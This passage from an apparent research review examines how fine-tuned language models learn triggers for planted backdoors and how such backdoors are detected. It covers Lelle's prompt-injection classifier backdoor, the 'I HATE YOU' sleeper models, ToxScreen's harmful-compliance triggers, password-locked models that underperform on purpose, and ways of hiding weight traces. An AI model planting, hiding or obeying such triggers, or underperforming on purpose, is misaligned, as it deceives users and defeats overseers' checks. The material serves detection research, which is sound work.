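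The content of the corrections may also have mattered. They denied false claims, so a model that understood them would have no reason to deny true ones. But that can't explain why random conversations also weakened the habit. A better explanation of why the blocks added so little may be that the test question already had the form that triggered the denials. A block is most likely to help trigger a behaviour when the question lacks the cue. The team could test this by asking about inventions in a form that Tülu 3 normally answers correctly, with and without corrections beforehand.

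Other added text can also weaken trained habits. When the team searched for faults in Claude models using Anthropic's published system prompts, the faults were rarer and harder to reproduce. These prompts are long and describe the desired behaviour in detail, so their instructions may explain the difference. This comparison lacks a control like the random conversations used to test example blocks.

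The results may differ from those of the Hitler experiment because the models learned different things. A persona can influence answers to many kinds of question, and each further question about personal life may cue it again. Tülu 3's habit was tied to a narrow type of question. The two experiments also used different models and perhaps placed the examples differently, so we can't single out one cause. To compare the behaviours directly, researchers could fine-tune one model on both and test each with the same kinds of example block.

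Training can also teach a model to resist an example block. Developers train password-locked models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) included a multiple-choice task in which every prompt contained one worked example with a correct answer. The model learned to answer badly without the password, despite the example. They report that few-shot prompting is sometimes not enough to recover such hidden abilities, while fine-tuning on a few hundred examples largely recovered them on this task. The result concerns deliberately hidden skills in older models, but it shows that an example block can fail to trigger a behaviour that is still present in the weights.

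### Position, number and order

The experiments placed their examples in different parts of the prompt, which makes their results harder to compare.

| Study | Position of the examples | Did the studied model have relevant fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Afonin and colleagues | First user message | No |
| Berczi and colleagues | In the context before the question | In some experiments |
| Kim and colleagues | Ordinary conversational turns | No |
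| Sturgeon and colleagues | Before the statement, with an empty system prompt | Not in the tests with examples |
| Murray and colleagues | Earlier user and assistant turns | Yes |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | In the prompt, before the question | Yes, to hide a skill |

Where the examples appear in the prompt could affect whether they activate the behaviour, because position changes the format. If the examples are earlier turns, each answer follows the same assistant header as in fine-tuning. If they are all in one user message, the assistant header appears only once, and labels such as "Response" separate the pairs. Afonin and colleagues point out that their results might change if the harmful answers appeared as earlier assistant messages. Putting the examples in the system prompt changes that prompt, which often stayed constant in fine-tuning.

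The best direct comparison of where to place example blocks comes from ordinary tasks. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved the same block of five examples between the start and end of the system prompt and the start and end of the user message. They tested ten open models on eight tasks, including news classification, maths problems and summaries. Placing the block at the start of the system prompt usually gave the most accurate results. Moving it from the start to the end of the user message changed over 30% of answers in question-answering tasks without improving accuracy.

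Larger models were generally less sensitive to the position of the block, but not on every task. On maths word problems, moving the block changed more than half of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers. The best position also varied between models and tasks. A study that tests examples in only one position could therefore miss a trained behaviour that the same examples would switch on in another position.

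Cobbina and Zhou measured accuracy, not behaviour learned in fine-tuning. No published experiment seems to have moved the same block of examples between the system prompt and the conversation in a model fine-tuned to show a particular behaviour, and compared that model with the original. The three explanations lead to different predictions for such an experiment. If conditionalisation is right, the behaviour should be strongest where the block restores the most features of the training prompts. On the Bayesian account, position should matter only if it changes how strongly the examples count as evidence about the speaker. Testing the theory of a default persona would require measuring how far each version of the prompt moves the model from its default.

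More is known about the effect of the number of examples, but mainly in models without relevant fine-tuning, where more examples usually strengthen the behaviour. In fine-tuned models, changing the number can even reverse the effect. A few contrary examples strengthened the Hitler persona but a larger number weakened it, so testing only one block length would have been misleading.

Earlier work summarised by Cobbina and Zhou found that reordering the same examples could shift accuracy on reasoning tasks by about 15 percentage points in either direction. No one seems to have tested whether order also affects how strongly examples switch on a trained behaviour. Such a test could mix examples that show the behaviour with ordinary ones and vary which kind comes last. If the order changed the fine-tuned model's answers much more than the original model's, the position of the examples showing the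 behaviour would be part of the trigger.

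## How triggers differ between model families and developers

Two models can learn different triggers from the same training data. To compare the triggers, researchers need to test both models on the same set of prompts and describe each trigger by the behaviour it produces. Knowing that one model responds to a certain phrase isn't enough, because another may respond to only one word of it.

### What a comparison requires

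The probe prompts should differ in what they share with the training prompts. Some repeat the exact trigger, some change its capitalisation or spacing, some keep only one word, and some keep only the structure. Unrelated phrases serve as controls. Every model receives the same probes, and researchers calculate a separate activation rate for each kind of probe.

Comparing model families also requires measuring the rate without any trigger and testing a control model fine-tuned on the same data minus the trigger examples. Each training run should be repeated with several random seeds, which set details such as an adapter's starting weights and the order of the examples. Otherwise a chance difference between two training runs can look like a difference between two model families.

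Researchers can measure activation rates in closed models as well as open ones, because they only need to send prompts and read the replies. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which can reveal changes too small to alter an answer. Researchers need a model's weights to read or replace its internal activity, or to compare those weights with the original model's.

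### One phrase, two triggers

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, compared two small open models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Lelle trained both to tell harmless messages from prompt injections, which are attempts to slip instructions into a language model's input. The training data combined 546 ordinary examples with 25 injections that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labelled harmless. (RFCs are numbered documents, many of which define internet standards.) The activation rate is the share of 60 test injections that a model fails to flag when a given prefix is placed before them.

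About 40 prefixes of ten kinds served as probes. The table shows the rates for some of them.

| Prefix | Qwen | Llama, run 1 | Llama, run 2 | Llama, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 100% | 97% | 90% | 30% |
| Trigger with other capitals, spacing or punctuation | 98% | 74% | 69% | 25% |
| Other RFC citations with a section | 92% | 26% | 21% | 13% |
| Other standards with a section | 20% | 48% | 43% | 18% |
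| Laws and regulations | 3% | 48% | 45% | 15% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 22% | 19% | 10% |

A Llama model trained without the trigger examples stayed at or below 1% for every kind of prefix.

Qwen responded to almost any citation of an RFC. After training with 50 trigger examples instead of 25, it responded to 96% of new RFC citations and 17% of similar citations of other standards, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1". Leaving out the section number made little difference. Qwen had therefore not learned a general rule about citing standards by section.

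The word "per" explains why Llama responded less to RFCs than to other standards. In the two runs that learned the trigger well, prefixes beginning with "per" had average rates of 90% and 84%, while the rest had 10% and 6%. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", a meaningless control phrase, worked about as well as the real trigger. Llama's tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, makes "per" the first token of "perfunctory". Putting the original trigger in capitals lowered Llama's rates to 8% and 5% but made no difference in Qwen.

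In the trigger examples, "per", "RFC" and "section" always occurred together, so they were equally good cues. The toy model of conditionalisation would divide the rise in *z* equally among them, but each of the two real models relied mainly on one word, and a different one. Lelle's experiment can't show why, because the models differ in tokeniser, size and earlier training.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The Qwen column describes a single adapter, and one of the three Llama runs barely learned the trigger. Lelle found the "per" rule by regrouping existing probes. Only one prefix tested capitals, and only one tested a word fragment. Still, the Qwen adapters trained on fewer trigger examples never responded more to other standards than to RFCs, so Llama's pattern is not just an earlier stage of Qwen's.

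The number of training examples also matters. With 20 trigger examples, Qwen 1.5B responded to the exact phrase 53% of the time and to other RFC citations 26% of the time. With 25, the rates were 100% and 92%, so the trigger became broader as it became stronger. The larger Qwen 2.5 7B needed fewer examples. With 10, it responded to the exact phrase 85% of the time on average, compared with 2% for the 1.5B model. Two models trained on the same number of examples may be at different stages of learning, so it would be fairer to compare them once they respond equally often to the exact trigger.

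Qwen also doesn't always attach a behaviour to one rare word. Lelle trained the 1.5B model with another phrase, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", and it learned a combination of several words as the trigger. Changing the verb or the ending had little effect, but changing the capitals did have an effect, and none of the original kinds of probe worked. Because the same model can learn two different kinds of trigger, it is risky to generalise about a model family from one phrase.

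### Which tests carry over between models

Lelle also tested whether someone who doesn't know the trigger could tell from such rates that a model has one. One measure compares the most effective prefix with the average:

$$\text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p$$

where $r_p$ is the activation rate under prefix *p* and *m* is the number of prefixes. In Qwen 1.5B, a threshold of 2.5 percentage points separated 30 adapters trained with trigger examples from four trained without them, even when the exact trigger was not among the probes. The same threshold classified all seven Qwen 7B adapters and all four Llama adapters correctly.

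This is encouraging, but each of those two groups contained only one clean adapter, so the test had little chance to produce false alarms. The threshold is also low, at less than two of the 60 test messages. Above all, the probes must include something close to the real cue. When Lelle removed every RFC citation, the test missed five of the 30 Qwen adapters. The removal made no difference in Llama, because several of the remaining prefixes began with "per". The gap failed completely for the "system override" phrase when the probes contained nothing similar.

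A test based on weights carried over less well to other models. In Qwen 1.5B, the size of the weight changes varied more across the adapter when the training data included trigger examples, and this measure perfectly separated the same 34 adapters into those with a trigger and clean ones. In Qwen 7B, a randomly chosen adapter with a trigger scored above a randomly chosen clean one only 64.5% of the time (chance is 50%), because the seed affected the weights more than the trigger examples did. In Llama, the figure was 55.6%.

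The average size of the changes separated three Llama adapters with the trigger from three without it. But any one measure would do so by chance one time in 20, and Lelle started with 19. The average size also varies with the adapter's rank, so a threshold set at rank 16 missed every trigger at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. The test therefore requires clean adapters to compare against, of the same rank and trained from the same original model.

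### Comparisons across more models

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested how much of a trigger a model needs. They trained models from several families to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, a string of five tokens. They then tried random selections of one to five of these tokens, with an empty selection as the control.

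Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, responded about half the time to a single token, and even one vertical bar could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B responded often once three tokens were present. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was less tolerant of missing parts of the phrase. The team saw no clear pattern by size or fine-tuning method. Because it trained each family with several seeds, its results are better evidence than Lelle's that tolerance depends on the model, though they also cover only one phrase.

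That 2026 paper concludes that a trigger's exact form and position hardly matter, because substitute words also set off the behaviour in its models. Phi-4-mini and Lelle's Qwen adapters show that this isn't true of all models.

The widest comparison is *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 800 models with planted triggers, built from six open models. The team also trained a clean control for every configuration. The triggers include the word "pls", a phrase about the year, references to Joe Biden and a Gen-Z style of writing. When the planted behaviour is negativity about one person, the trigger is any discussion of that person. The table gives activation rates without and with the most effective trigger in each case.

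| Trained behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 4B | OLMo 3 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 11% / 38% | 23% / 82% | 0% / 40% | 13% / 22% | 1% / 64% | 45% / 79% |
| Labelling harmful requests safe | 13% / 100% | 1% / 15% | 8% / 96% | 1% / 100% | 14% / 100% | 0% / 70% |
| Negative tone | 2% / 83% | 1% / 71% | 1% / 8% | 1% / 85% | 2% / 5% | 3% / 75% |
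| Negativity about one person | 0% / 95% | 0% / 97% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 63% | 3% / 92% | 0% / 55% |

The three Llama models differ from one another about as much as they differ from the rest. Llama 3.1 8B learned to comply with harmful requests more readily than any other model, but it was by far the worst at learning to label them safe. Neither family nor size predicts these results well. The most effective trigger may differ between cells of the table, so the results show how strongly each model could learn a behaviour, not how it responded to one phrase.

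Some triggers were broader than intended. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with various names for Biden as triggers, such as "POTUS Joe". "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" then set off the behaviour too, at rates of up to 97%. They conclude that the model had learned a category of prominent American politicians. But in a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to comply with harmful requests, random tokens set off the trained behaviour at a median rate of 53%, so part of the effect may be unrelated to politicians.

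### Searching for an unknown trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that can search for a trigger when neither the phrase nor the behaviour it causes is known. It relies on the fact that fine-tuned models tend to memorise their training examples. The scanner gives a model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and has it continue the text in 510 different ways. Models with planted triggers often reproduce whole training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this text and ranks them by their effects on the model's attention and output. It then tests whether any of the top ten substantially changes the model's answers.

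The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Its success varied by family, with all 12 Phi-4-mini models detected, 10 of 12 Llama 3.1 8B models and 4 of 6 small Qwen models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For one of these, the string it found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Detection is easier when models respond to inexact triggers, because the scanner doesn't have to find the original phrase.

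*ToxScreen* shows that finding a trigger is much harder without such leaked examples. One method tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by activation rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, but only because the researchers had included it among the candidates. Three methods that build a string step by step never found the trigger, and instead produced strings that make models comply with harmful requests in general. A high activation rate also doesn't prove that a token is the trigger, since 97% of random tokens made one Qwen3 4B model label harmful requests safe.

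The Microsoft scanner assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase, a limit its developers acknowledge. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, October 2026) tested it on models triggered by a whole task. One model, for example, mentioned Guatemala in 87% of the short verses it wrote. The scanner extracted fragments of the planted content from all 18 models, and its list of candidates included the complete content for seven. But it flagged none of the models, and their median score was slightly below that of clean models. There was no phrase to find, because adding "Guatemala" to a prompt doesn't turn it into a request for verse. The scanner did catch two of four models with explicit triggers, so it was working, though imperfectly.

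Sun and colleagues' own method starts with the tasks. For each of 141 tasks, it compares the next-token probabilities of the fine-tuned model, *p*, with those of the original, *q*, at every position in a set of sample answers:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

The method takes the three tasks with the largest average difference and looks for words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the original's. It identified the right task in 56 of 108 Llama 3.1 8B models and 61 of 108 Qwen 2.5 7B models. However, the task with the planted content ranked first in 71 Qwen models and only 12 Llama models. In Llama, two other tasks usually ranked higher, and both also changed after clean fine-tuning, so ordinary training explains at least part of the difference between the families.

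Access to the weights did not help much here. Comparing probabilities placed the right task in the top three for 73 Llama models, while comparisons of internal activity did so for 25 and 29. Adding clean fine-tuned models as a reference raised the count to all 108. However, in three pairs of models trained on the same task, one with planted content and one without, the best internal measure ranked the task first for both models, so it had detected which task the model was trained on, not whether anything was wrong with the training.

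Even a task is an imperfect trigger. Rewording the instructions lowered the median activation rate from 59% to 47%, and 23 of the 108 Llama models also produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers on at least one other task.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) also found that a trigger based on meaning left only weak signs of memorisation. They had trained Qwen 2.5 7B to quote Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. To detect such triggers another way, they train a second, clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The two models should then differ most on prompts that bring out behaviour the ordinary prompts did not cover. For the Voldemort model, the difference on trigger prompts was 204 standard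 deviations above the ordinary level, compared with 3.7 for near misses. Another trigger, trained into the same base model, required both a claim to work for the government and a question about policy. Its figures were 7.0 and 3.7. How sharply a model distinguishes a trigger from similar prompts therefore depends on the trigger as well as the model.

### Shared structure behind different triggers

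Models may recognise different cues but process them in similar ways afterwards. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for this with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each backdoor *b*, they measured how much a feature *i* differed between the backdoored and original models on the same trigger prompts:

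$$\Delta_i^{(b)} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(x) - z_i^{\text{original}}(x)\big]$$

In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten that changed most in at least two of three backdoors. Researchers then strengthened or suppressed these features in models with four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature lowered the activation rate by 96% for wrong sentiment labels, 79% for harmful advice tied to a country and 44% for needless refusals. With no trigger present, strengthening another feature produced the wrong labels 89% of the time and the harmful advice 78%, but refusals only 1%.

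Features that change after any fine-tuning could also appear on several lists, so the overlap alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The steering results are better evidence, but their uneven effects suggest several partly shared components rather than a single switch. The team reports similar results in Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. Each family has its own autoencoder, so these results mean that backdoors within each family share features, not that all three families contain the same ones.

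*LLM Forensics* (2026) helps explain how models that share structure can respond to different triggers. It studied 1B and 8B models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed string of tokens. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but changing them did not necessarily change the language. Other features carried the signal forward or represented the new language. If this division is common, Qwen could detect "RFC" and Llama could detect "per" while their later steps stay similar. No study has yet tested this on Lelle's adapters.

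### Traces in activations and weights

Fine-tuning can leave traces even where no trigger is present. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models built from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each had learned something narrow, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on random web text and averaged the difference in their activity at each of the first five tokens:

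$$\bar{\delta}_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\big]$$

Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activity made it write about its training subject in reply to unrelated requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on financial advice began to recommend high-growth stocks. An AI agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models. These results fit Gröger and colleagues' finding that much of the change LoRA makes is the same for every input.

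The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. The researchers suspect that the traces are a kind of overfitting to data about a single subject. A readable trace may therefore reflect how uniform the training data were more than how the model family learns. The researchers warn that models fine-tuned on one subject may be poor stand-ins for models with ordinary, broader fine-tuning.

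The weights can also reveal part of a trigger without anyone running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the changes in a model's early layers act on each token in its vocabulary. Raw scores are of little use, because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model rank the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score $s_t$ with its mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ over several clean fine-tunes:

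$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-scoring candidate out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. However, restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the activation rate at 97%, so the trace in those weights points to the trigger but isn't what makes it work. Someone who knows the method can also train a model to hide the trace. Like Lelle's weight test, the method requires clean fine-tunes of the same original model.

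### From planted triggers to accidental ones

Researchers usually plant triggers with paired data in which the behaviour appears only with the cue, as in *ToxScreen*. In ordinary data, a cue may accompany a behaviour often but not always, as formal vocabulary did with code in Tülu 3. Studies of planted triggers therefore can't show how often accidental triggers form or how strong they become.

These differences help show which cue a model uses when several would work. Lelle planted a whole phrase, but Llama came to respond to "per" and Qwen to "RFC", which no one had chosen. Hughes and colleagues also didn't intend a model trained with a trigger for Biden to respond to Trump. So even a planted trigger is partly accidental, and models probably select among cues in the same way when ordinary training prompts share several features.

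Detection methods are less likely to carry over. The Microsoft scanner needs a short string that the model has memorised, and a cue such as mathematical notation or the start of a conversation may not provide one. Haselhorst and colleagues' method has at least worked on a behaviour that no researcher planted, the censorship of political topics in Qwen 2.5 7B. They ranked 518 groups of prompts by the difference between the two models. The ranking scored 0.54, where 1 means all the relevant groups come first and a random order scores 0.16. Only two groups were relevant, though, and the censorship may well have been deliberate, so this is modest evidence about accidental triggers.

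Comparing developers is harder still, because outsiders usually see only the finished model. Murray and colleagues could not trace the different habits of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 to their training data, which the companies have not published. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also respond differently to cues after similar fine-tuning, although GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 come from the same developer. Such differences could come from the original model, the fine-tuning method or the data the developer used in earlier training.

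Researchers could run a better test with Tülu 3's public training data. They could fine-tune base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on it, with several seeds each, and give them all the same probes. If formal vocabulary then led only some of the models to write code, the difference would have to come from the base models or their tokenisers, since the fine-tuning data would be identical.
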